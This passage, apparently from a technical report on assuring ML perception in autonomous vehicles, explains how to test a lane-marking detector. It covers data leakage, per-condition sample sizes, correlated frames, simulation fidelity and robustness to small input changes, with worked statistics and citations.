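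Such a network is hard to reconcile with DA-04 if the objective extends to the supplier's data, because nobody can trace where those data came from. The team can still build a private test set that covers the whole ODD, using new images collected after the supplier released the network. This keeps the test independent, but the origin of the training data remains unknown, so the case for the detector must rely more heavily on testing.

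### Coverage that exists only on paper

Every count depends on the recorded conditions, and errors in these records distort rare cells the most. Suppose 0.5% of images show heavy rain, and a team takes its weather values from a station several kilometres away. If those values wrongly mark 1% of the other images as heavy rain, about two thirds of the images in the heavy-rain cells show something else. The cells look full, but the detector's results for heavy rain come mostly from easier weather. An audit of the records should therefore sample from each rare cell, because a random sample of the whole dataset would contain very few images from those cells.

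Near-duplicates inflate counts in a similar way. At 100 frames per second, a car travelling at 31 metres per second takes about 1,600 images on a 500-metre stretch of road. If the team splits these images at random between training and test sets, nearly every test image will have a training image taken 31 centimetres away. The detector can then score well by memorizing the road. The team should instead assign whole drives, and preferably whole places, to one set or the other.

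Even when the sets are kept separate, images of one road do not represent many roads. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of images per runway may be so alike that the model overfits, while a few dozen per runway may miss the extremes of each parameter. For lane markings, the paint, asphalt and street lamps vary between road authorities, and none of them is an attribute in the example ODD. The team should therefore report the number of separate places and drives in each cell alongside the number of images, because a cell for worn lines on wet, unlit bends might hold 1,600 images of the same bend on the same night.

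## Testing the trained model and counting what the tests prove

A tester runs the trained detector on labelled images, counts its errors and estimates how often it will err on the road. The reliability of that estimate depends on how the team chose the images and how many are independent of one another.

### Test data from other places, times and cars

The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data that are disjoint from the training data. But two different image files can show the same stretch of road.

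Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how much training near the test locations raises scores on NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path. In its original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a second split in which the training and test scenes come from separate regions, trained each model on both splits, and tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher (out of 100) when they had trained on the original split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, gained 1.5 points. For one planner, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere.

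Two of the planners also draw a map of the road, which is closer to what a lane-marking detector does. One planner's overlap with the true map for lane centre lines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.337 to 0.116 when training and testing used separate regions. The version trained on the original split did slightly better on centre lines hidden from the car's sensors (0.354) than on visible ones (0.324), so it had probably memorised the road. An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues found no loss after removing Pittsburgh from the training data, but tested on partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues found a loss of about 11 points for two other planners on recorded scenes from Pittsburgh. A lane-marking team that tests on recorded drives should therefore expect the problem.

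The same reasoning applies to time, vehicles and sensors. Paint wears and road crews renew it, so images from the training months show only one state of each line. Each camera has its own mounting angle, lens and noise, which a network can adapt to. The team should hold out whole places, a later period, and at least one vehicle and one camera unit from training, and report the result for each. A large drop in performance on the held-out camera, for example, would mean that the detector depends on the cameras used in training. For a shuttle with a fixed route, however, the detector can legitimately memorize the road as long as the road stays the same.

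Software can find some of the leaks between training and test sets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method of comparing the two sets' perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay similar when images look alike. This finds near-copies but may miss two images of the same bend in different weather, so the team still needs to know where every image was taken. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. Such a team might also think of a condition the developers forgot, such as temporary lines at roadworks.

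### Errors that matter to the steering

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows the effect of long errors in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. Below 75%, the car could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. The test report should therefore include the longest gap as well as recall.

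Some teams calculate the risk that a detector fails over a sequence of frames from its error rate on single frames. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a sign detector that must succeed in at least *h* of *n* frames, using the binomial distribution, which assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose the detector must succeed in 3 of 5 frames and succeeds in 90% of frames overall. It fails in 0.9% of sequences if errors are independent, but in 10% if all five frames succeed or fail together. *The missing link* (2021) lets the formula that connects frames to sequences differ between conditions, which seems sensible because errors may last longer in spray than in sunshine.

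Counting the sequences directly is safer. A tester can replay whole recorded drives through the detector and tracker and count how often the position error exceeds the York limit of 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The tester should also record missed lines and false lines separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs that record failures without their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

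### Results for each slice

A slice is the subset of the data that shares stated conditions, such as rain at night. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The detector found 65.3% of the people overall and 65.0% on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 were among 24,650 people, so they hardly affected the average. Training encourages such gaps because, as the National Academies explain, a network can lower its overall error by doing better in common conditions at the expense of rare ones.

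In the foggy slice, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. If those people are independent samples, recall there is below 0.42 with 95% confidence, so the detector is clearly worse there than on average. Herd and colleagues are too generous in treating this slice as a case where recall looks adequate but the evidence is thin. However, the 22 people may come from only a few images, which would make the evidence weaker than the count suggests. Another slice, trucks in fog at night, contained a single truck, which the detector missed. The method combines that miss with a neutral starting assumption to give an expected recall of 0.33, but a safety report should call this slice untested.

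### How many images a claim needs

Suppose the detector fails on a fraction *p* of the images in a slice. The probability that it gets through *n* independent images without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is at most some limit, the tester needs enough images that a detector exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

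For a limit of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995. The images must be a random sample of the slice, and the claim applies only to the conditions they came from.

The team needs this many images for each slice about which it makes the claim. The example ODD has 16 pairs of weather and light, so the team needs 16 × 2,995 = 47,920 images, spread evenly over the pairs. The 95% confidence still applies only to each pair separately. If the detector were exactly at the limit in all 16 pairs, the probability that at least one would pass by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. To have 95% confidence in all the slices together, the team can divide the 5% by the number of slices. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses this correction for the detection rates in its bins.

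| Slices | Images per slice, 95% for each | Total | Images per slice, 95% for all jointly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 16 weather-and-light pairs | 2,995 | 47,920 | 5,766 | 92,256 |
| All 1,296 combinations | 2,995 | 3.9 million | 10,158 | 13.2 million |

Leaving out the combinations that cannot occur reduces the number of independent images needed from 3.9 million to 3.2 million. Few teams could collect that many, so the rest have to choose the slices in which they most need a separate claim.

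Demanding no failures can also reject good detectors. A detector that fails on 1 image in 10,000, ten times better than required, passes a single test of 2,995 images 74% of the time but all 16 tests less than 1% of the time. The team can allow one failure per slice, which raises the number of images per slice to about 4,740. It must choose this allowance before the test, because adding images whenever a failure turns up gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

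The same formula shows why no such test can demonstrate that the York team's top-level requirement is met. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. Ten thousand cars, each driven two hours a day, would need 41 years, and the test might have to start again if the network changed. Redundant sensors lower the reliability that each subsystem must be shown to have, but not by enough to make testing practical. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculated that testing them would take between 36.9 billion and 494 trillion frames, depending on the assumptions.

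*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines driving data with earlier evidence, such as other verification results, in a conservative Bayesian calculation. This can reduce the amount of driving needed, but the safety claim then relies on the earlier evidence. Tests of the component can show a failure rate per image or short sequence. The rest of the safety argument has to come from the tracker, the car's other safeguards and the analysis that connects them.

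### Frames that fail together

Because failures tend to persist from frame to frame, a clip contains less evidence than its number of frames suggests. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several members of a household. If *N* frames come in clips of *m* frames each, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a clip, the effective number of independent frames is:

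N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A test set of 100,000 frames, in 1,000 clips of 100 with a correlation of 0.5 within each clip, has an effective sample size of 100,000 / 50.5, or about 1,980. If the detector never fails on these frames, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most about 1.5 in 1,000. Treating the frames as independent would give 3 in 100,000, which is about 50 times too low.

Longer clips hardly help, because at this correlation 1,000 clips of any length are equivalent to at most 2,000 independent frames. To reach the equivalent of 2,995 independent frames, the team needs about 1,513 clips of 100 frames each.

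In a continuous recording, the correlation between frames fades as the time between them grows. For correlation that falls exponentially, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the effective number of observations as roughly the number of frames divided by twice the correlation time, measured in frames. If the correlation time is one second at 100 frames per second, an hour of driving has 360,000 frames but only about 1,800 effective observations.

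All these calculations need the correlation between *failures*, which the tester cannot estimate from a test without failures. The tester can estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or assume the worst and count each clip as one sample. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes the probability that a failure follows a failure in its reliability model, so an assessor can see how much the claim depends on that probability.

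Clips from one drive may also share a dirty windscreen or a low sun. Poh and colleagues therefore calculate their uncertainty with a bootstrap over whole drives, repeatedly drawing drives at random from their data and recomputing the score. This works well for average scores, but if no drive contains a failure, every draw gives zero and the interval has no width. In that case, the zero-failure bound is better, with drives as the samples.

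### Weighting the slices by how often they occur

A driver or regulator also wants to know how often the detector fails in ordinary use. The estimate is the sum, over all slices, of each slice's share of driving multiplied by its failure rate:

failure rate in use = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_k p_k

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this sum to whole driving scenarios in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that an error rate weighted by operational frequency is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

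| Slice (illustrative) | Share of driving | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Wet road, daylight or street lighting | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.0010 |
| Wet road, unlit night | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0067 |

Wet, unlit nights are the rarest slice but account for three quarters of the failures. Halving the failure rate on those nights would reduce total failures by 37%, while halving it on dry roads would reduce them by only 5%.

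The rarest slice usually has the least data. If its failure rate of 0.1 came from 2 failures in 20 independent images, the true rate could be as high as 0.28 at 95% confidence, and the total would rise to 0.016. The total also depends on the weights, and would be 0.012 if unlit wet nights made up 10% of driving and dry roads 65%. Herd and colleagues obtained the same expected recall to four decimal places with and without weighting, apparently because they took the weights from the test data, so the weighting corrected nothing.

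Test results should include each slice as well as the total. A driver on a wet, unlit road faces a failure rate of 0.1, however well the detector works on dry days.

### How repeated use spoils a test set

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its detector, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If each version is tested on its own fresh set of 2,995 images, the probability that at least one passes without a failure is 64%. If all versions share one set, the probability is lower, because similar versions tend to fail on the same images. But the developers can study those images and retrain until the failures disappear, which in effect turns the test set into training data.

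Reusing a test set often inflates scores less than theory predicts. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models for image and language tasks and compared choosing the settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. Using the test set inflated the scores on every benchmark, but the inflation was often small compared with other random variation, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies that built new test sets for old benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones.

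This is less reassuring for safety than for research, because a safety requirement is an absolute limit, not a ranking. An inflation of 0.2 percentage points might not change a ranking, but it is twice a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Reporting results for each slice of a test set makes reusing the set riskier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that, in the worst case, the test-set size needed to track the best score grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. For a fixed number of criteria, it grows with the logarithm of the number of models tested, but with enough criteria it grows with the square root of that number. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks and measured the 90th-percentile gap between scores on reused and fresh data. Averaged across the benchmarks, this gap was 8.4 points when the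 feedback covered several tasks and 4.1 points when it covered only an overall score. The attacks used thousands of submissions, so ordinary development may do far less harm.

The developers still need results for each slice to improve the detector, so a team can give them a development test set and keep the final set sealed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a way to reuse a sealed set. Developers learn only whether a version passed, and the tester divides the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could occur. If the team allows ten attempts and stops at the first pass, the sequences can differ only in how many attempts have failed so far, so each attempt gets a tenth of the 5%. The zero-failure test then needs 5,296 images instead of 2,995, less than twice as many for ten attempts.

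### Bounds calculated from the training data

Generalisation bounds are an alternative to a separate test set. They limit the error on new data by adding a penalty to the training error. In the PAC-Bayes approach, the penalty depends on how far training moved the network from a starting assumption. A common form, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n]

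Here *n* is the number of training samples, P is a distribution over networks chosen before seeing the samples, Q is the distribution after training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For large networks, this divergence used to be so great that the bounds were uninformative, guaranteeing only an error below 200%, as *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) notes.

Recent bounds are much better but still loose. For networks that read handwritten digits, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a guaranteed error of at most 8.8% to 9.4%, while the measured test error is 0.8% to 1.0%. The same 10,000 test images give a tighter bound on their own, since 100 errors among them put the true error rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of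 PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), on harder image tasks the method becomes equivalent to holding out test data, but more complex.

Classical PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with randomly varied weights, not to the fixed network in the car, though *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) lists newer bounds for fixed networks. The usual versions assume that training samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the data in operation, but consecutive video frames are not independent. For a lane-marking detector, a bound of this kind currently adds almost nothing to a good test set.

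### Scenario tests

Testers can draw images or drives at random, or they can choose situations in which they expect failures. Sahu and Carlan recommend choosing test data that reveal defects, and expect measured performance to drop when a team adds such data. The drop is useful to developers, but the resulting error rate, like one from a balanced test set, is a poor estimate of the rate in normal driving.

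Chosen scenarios are not always better than random tests at finding faults either. Zhao and colleagues compare the two in a simple model with one fault. Suppose the fault affects 1 drive in 10,000, and the team can run 10,000 tests. Random tests find it 63% of the time. The team could instead run 100 tests in each of 100 scenarios. If the fault affects a tenth of the drives in one rare scenario, these tests almost certainly find it. But if it is spread thinly over a scenario that makes up half of all driving, they find it only 2% of the time. Even after covering every scenario, the team cannot estimate the remaining risk unless it knows how often each scenario occurs and how often the detector fails in it.

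### Simulation as test evidence

A simulator can run millions of tests, but its results can be wrong in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when the simulator hides a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces a failure that would not happen on the road. Of the 235 studies it reviews, only 61 reported more than one family of measurements, such as perception and vehicle behaviour together. A study that shows only that simulated images look realistic does not establish whether the car would pass the same tests on a real road.

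Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception. For rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare simulated rain with real rain instead of trusting the intensity set on the device. A simulated test at 10 mm per hour would count as heavy rain in the example ODD, but its drops might blur the lines much less than real drops would.

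In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence networks relied on as well as their outputs. They gave three fixed networks, one of which marks lane lines, 96 real road images and generated versions of the same scenes. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and treated the changed areas as the evidence the network relied on. Agreement between the outputs on real and generated images was at best weakly related to agreement between these areas. A network could therefore give the same output in simulation while relying on different parts of the scene.

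The result is less clear for lane lines than this suggests. Agreement between the lane-line outputs averaged only 0.10 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there were probably few cases of close agreement to examine. A second method of locating the evidence also ranked the image generators differently. With agreement this low, a tester could not use these generated images to predict the detector's errors on the real ones.

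Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check on whether simulated and real failure rates match. In their example, 500 road tests produce 17 near-misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated tests produce 45 (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the confidence to 91%. After the team improves the simulator, it passes the check, and 50,000 further simulated tests give a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

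That narrow range describes the simulator, and with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the rate on the road could still be nearly 5%. The 500 road tests also limit the precision of the comparison, and if the team keeps adjusting the simulator until it matches them, the team is reusing a test set. The check hardly works for rare failures, as the authors acknowledge. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, 500 road tests have a 61% chance of containing no failure, and a simulator that never produces one would then appear to match perfectly.

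## Why correct behaviour must survive small changes to the input

A passed test shows that the detector was right about one image, but requirements apply to whole regions of inputs, such as every dry daylight image with a marking beside the lane. A camera almost never records the same image twice, even of an unchanged scene, because sensor noise varies between frames. A test result is therefore useful only if the detector also behaves correctly on images close to the tested one.

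A random test set provides part of this link, because it puts an upper limit on the share of similar images on which the detector fails, but it does not show where in the input space the failures are. If they fill one small region, a car whose images enter that region may stay in it for longer than the 143 frames the York requirements allow.

Delseny and colleagues list robustness and specifiability as separate challenges, but Kuwajima and colleagues found that the two are closely connected. They checked 366 elements of a software quality standard against four weaknesses of learned models. Missing requirements and missing robustness had the greatest effect, and they affected similar measures. Many of these measures are ratios, such as the number of incorrect functions divided by the number considered. Nobody can determine the denominator without requirements, or reliably count the numerator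 if a slight change to the input can reverse the output.

### From tested points to whole regions

Let g be the intended function, f the trained model, and D the set of inputs that the component's ODD allows. The team has tested the model on points x₁ to x_n, its outputs matched the labels, and the labels were right, so f(x_i) = g(x_i) at every tested point. Choose a way of measuring distance between inputs, and a radius r. The argument needs three premises:

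1. Stable intent: g(x) = g(x_i) for every x in D within distance r of x_i.
2. Stable model: f(x) = f(x_i) for every x in D within distance r of x_i.
3. Coverage: every x in D lies within distance r of some tested point.

It follows that the model is correct everywhere in D. To prove this, take any x in D. By coverage, some tested point x_i lies within distance r of it. Then:

f(x) = f(x_i) = g(x_i) = g(x)

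The first equality holds because the model is stable, the second because the model passed the test with a correct label, and the third because the intent is stable.

The stable-model premise is that the model is locally robust at each tested point. Local robustness is also necessary wherever the intent is stable, because a correct model must give the same answer across a region that has only one right answer. Global robustness applies the same requirement to all inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the usual global measures average local results over a dataset. In the strict sense, a model is globally robust only if its answer stays the same under every permitted change to every input, which almost never happens in practice.

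A lane-marking detector returns positions, so requiring its output to stay exactly the same under small input changes is too strict. Suppose within distance *r* of a tested image the true line moves by at most *a*, the reported line moves by at most *b*, and the error on the tested image is at most *e*. The error on any image in that region is then at most *a* + *b* + *e*. If *a*, *b* and *e* are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30 metres, this bound is 0.55 metres, which is within the York limit of 0.66 metres. If the reported line can move by 0.35 metres instead, the bound is 0.70 metres, which exceeds the limit, so the argument fails even though the detector passed every test.

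### How each premise can fail

Researchers usually measure the distance between two images by the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common radius for small colour photographs is 0.031, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Suppose a worn line is 16 levels brighter than the asphalt. Darkening the paint by 8 levels and brightening the asphalt by 8 removes the line completely, so the correct answer changes within that radius. A detector that gives the same answer with and without the line must be wrong about one of the two images.

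Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer evidence that such cases are rare in public datasets. They measured the smallest distance between training images with different labels, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. They call data r-separated if this distance is at least 2r, so the usual radius should be compared with half the distance.

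| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between labels | Half the distance, in radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

These distances are measured between collected images, but the region around each image also contains images that nobody collected. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images on MNIST. They changed each pixel by at most 0.3 and tried to make human judges see a different digit. An automated method succeeded for 21% of the digits and manual editing for 26%, even though 0.3 is less than 0.37, which is half the smallest distance between training images with different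 labels. A gap between classes in the collected data is therefore weak evidence that the intended label stays the same under small changes.

Traffic wears lane markings to every degree between fresh paint and bare asphalt, so D includes the intermediate cases, even if one could argue that it excludes digits like these because nobody writes them.

Adversarial examples show how the stable-model premise can fail. They are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount to make the model give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Finding one disproves local robustness at that point, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might succeed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) states that computing exactly how often a network withstands all changes of a given size is in general NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. Engineers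 can restrict the network so that its scores change only slowly with the input, then calculate a cautious lower bound on how often it withstands such changes. Other tools try to prove local robustness for an existing network.

### How many points coverage takes

The coverage premise becomes much harder to satisfy as the number of inputs grows. If every input ranges from 0 to 1 and the team divides the space into cells with sides of 0.2, each input has five intervals, and *k* inputs give 5ᵏ cells.

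| Inputs | Cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 784 (the pixels of one MNIST digit) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

A cell of this size matches the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, since every point in it is within 0.1 of its centre. Most of the 10⁵⁴⁸ cells contain only meaningless patterns, but nobody has a list of the rest.

Measuring distance in the ODD's attributes instead of pixels makes coverage feasible, because there are only six attributes. But it makes the other two premises much harder to defend. Two images can have the same rainfall, light and curvature but differ in nearly every pixel, and the lines may be in different places, so a test on one image is poor evidence about the other.

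The argument is therefore suitable as a guarantee for components with a few numerical inputs, such as the collision avoidance networks, which have five. For a component that uses camera images, it mainly helps an assessor see which evidence is missing.

### Estimating a probability instead

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give up the guarantee and estimate how often the model will fail. They divide the input space into *m* small cells and calculate:

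λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Here Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, λ_i is the share of that cell on which the model is wrong, and λ is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. The formula is the same frequency-weighted sum that testers use for slices, except that each cell should be small enough to need only one label. Because λ_i can be any fraction, the model no longer has to be perfectly stable within a cell, though the intended label still does.

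Their main example has points on a square, each with one of two labels.

1. They find the smallest distance between two points with different labels, 0.004013, and choose cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate each Op_i from where the data lie, placing a kernel on every data point.
3. They give each cell a label. A cell that contains data takes the label of its data. In an empty cell, the model's own outputs at random points decide the label by majority. A cell with conflicting data counts as entirely wrong.
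4. They run the model on random points in each cell and count how often it disagrees with the cell's label.
5. They combine the results into an estimate of λ and an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

They applied the same steps to two more artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense. For images they had to take shortcuts. They used a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided the compressed space into cells, and checked only the most frequently used ones. They tested robustness within those cells on the full images.

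| Dataset | Error on test data | Average error over cells | Estimate of λ | Reported upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| MNIST, 170,000 cells | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% | None |
| CIFAR-10, 23,000 cells | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% | None |

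The weights make a clear difference on MNIST, where the model is much more reliable in the common cells than in the rare ones. The running time is moderate for a research dataset. The MNIST run takes about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds per cell, and the CIFAR-10 run takes 43 hours at 6.74 seconds per cell.

The results for the artificial data are hard to accept. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent operating conditions, so the test error and λ should estimate the same quantity. But for the sparse data, λ is about a tenth of the test error. The labelling of empty cells is a more likely cause of the low figures than the robustness of the models, which is the explanation they give. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, its own votes give the cell the wrong label and step 4 finds no errors. This would also explain why the difference is largest for the sparse data and smallest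 for the dense data. They concede that the voting rule is a strong assumption where a model performs very badly.

The upper bounds also appear to contain an error. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the printed bounds match the printed variances only without the square root. If the variances are right, the bound for the main example is about 0.88%, not 0.49%. Alternatively, the variance column may contain standard deviations.

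A lane-marking team could still use the idea without the voting rule. It could apply small random changes that cannot change where the line is to each independently labelled test image, and weight the failures by how often that kind of image occurs. Images far from any labelled one would count as untested.

### Deliberate changes, bad weather and altered scenes

An adversarial test searches for the most harmful change within a permitted range. Safaei and colleagues used a related search to compare real and simulated driving images. A corruption test applies changes that occur without an attacker, such as noise, blur or frost, and measures their average effect. Sahu and Carlan ran a test of this kind with artificial fog. A semantic change alters the contents of the scene. The detector's output should change if a new line is painted on the road, but not if a passing lorry is repainted.

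Adversarial and corruption tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector. If one in a billion of the noise patterns within the range is harmful, random noise will almost never find one, while a good adversarial search may find one in seconds. Dong and colleagues argue that the proportion of harmful changes usually matters more than whether any exist, because every real application accepts some level of risk. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but less so if somebody could put a sticker on the road, because an attacker does not choose patterns at random.

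The most recent guidance among standards is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a December draft that may still change. It requires developers to derive the input changes from the intended domain before designing the network, and to justify how strong each one is. They must test each change alone where possible and also in meaningful combinations, and set the pass mark before the assessment. In the draft, "stability" means that the output does not change, and "sensitivity" means that it stays within a set range. The draft also calls for a new check when engineers move a network to hardware with different numerical precision, since rounding can affect robustness.

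Under one of the draft's methods, a network counts as robust if the change lowers its performance by less than the threshold. A small drop is not enough for safety. A detector whose recall falls from 0.60 to 0.59 in fog has a smaller drop than one whose recall falls from 0.95 to 0.92, but it misses about five times as many lines in fog. The team therefore needs to set a minimum recall in fog as well as a maximum drop.

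### Choosing how large the changes should be

The range of changes should come from the ODD and from measurements of the sensor. Take fog in the example ODD, which includes visibility down to 200 metres. A usual definition of visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to about 5% of its original value, so at distance *s* the remaining contrast is roughly:

e^(−3s / visibility)

At 50 metres, with a visibility of 200 metres, 47% of the contrast remains. A line that is 60 levels brighter than the asphalt in clear air is then only 28 levels brighter. Reducing the difference by 32 levels means changing some pixels by at least 16, twice the common radius of 8. A robustness test with a radius of 8 would therefore not include fog that the ODD explicitly allows. If the team raised the radius to 16, the test would include images in which any line less than 32 levels brighter than the road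 had disappeared.

No single radius solves this problem, because fog changes an image in a particular way, while a radius only limits how much the pixels change. It works better to describe fog by visibility and test the detector from 200 to 1,000 metres. A limit on pixel changes makes more sense for sensor noise. Engineers can find the range of noise by recording a motionless scene many times at each exposure and gain setting and measuring how much the frames vary.

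Changes in the camera's mounting need another kind of test, because the correct output changes too. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera sideways by one degree shifts the image by about 17 pixels. Many pixel values change drastically, and the reported lines should also shift by about 17 pixels.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human performance to set the range. They chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, linked to hazards in a published catalogue for computer vision. About 2,000 people looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images.

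The strength of a change needs a common scale, since brightening a dark photograph may help while brightening a pale one hurts. Hu and colleagues use a standard measure of image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF), and define the visual change as 1 − VIF, or 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image. They then find the point at which people's performance drops significantly. Up to that point, a component must meet two requirements:

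- Its accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. For frost, this applies up to a visual change of 0.84.
- It must give the same answer as on the original image at least as often as it does under the slightest changes. For frost, this applies up to 0.91.

Checking the second requirement, that the model preserve its answers, takes no labels. It also reveals errors that cancel out under the first requirement, that the model preserve its accuracy. Under one kind of image compression, one of seven models ranked second for preserving accuracy but last for preserving its answers.

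None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the requirements allow no drop in accuracy, so a model can fail them after a small loss. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had an accuracy of 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% with added noise. The check adds a margin of about one percentage point for uncertainty, so the model would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy images to pass. More test images would reduce the margin, but a model would still fail if it misclassified one more image in a million. A team should derive the permitted drop from its safety requirements. Some of the other losses were substantial, and one CIFAR-10 model lost eight points of accuracy under changes in contrast.

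The human limits do not transfer to other tasks. Even for cars, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.84 on larger photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10's tiny ones. For lane markings, the team would have to show people road images and ask where the lines are. The resulting range is only a minimum, because the example ODD includes heavy rain, but the human-based requirement does not apply when people cannot see a line through heavy spray.

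### When the output ought to change

A detector that ignores the camera and always reports the same two lines is perfectly robust to changes in its input, but it also misses the changes that matter. Trained networks can have a milder form of this fault. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and not sensitive enough to relevant ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. They trace the fault partly to the usual training objective.

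Training for robustness can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to withstand limited pixel changes were more vulnerable than ordinary networks to changes in an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network that provably labels 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. They altered digits within that limit until people read them differently, for example turning a 3 into a 5. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand.

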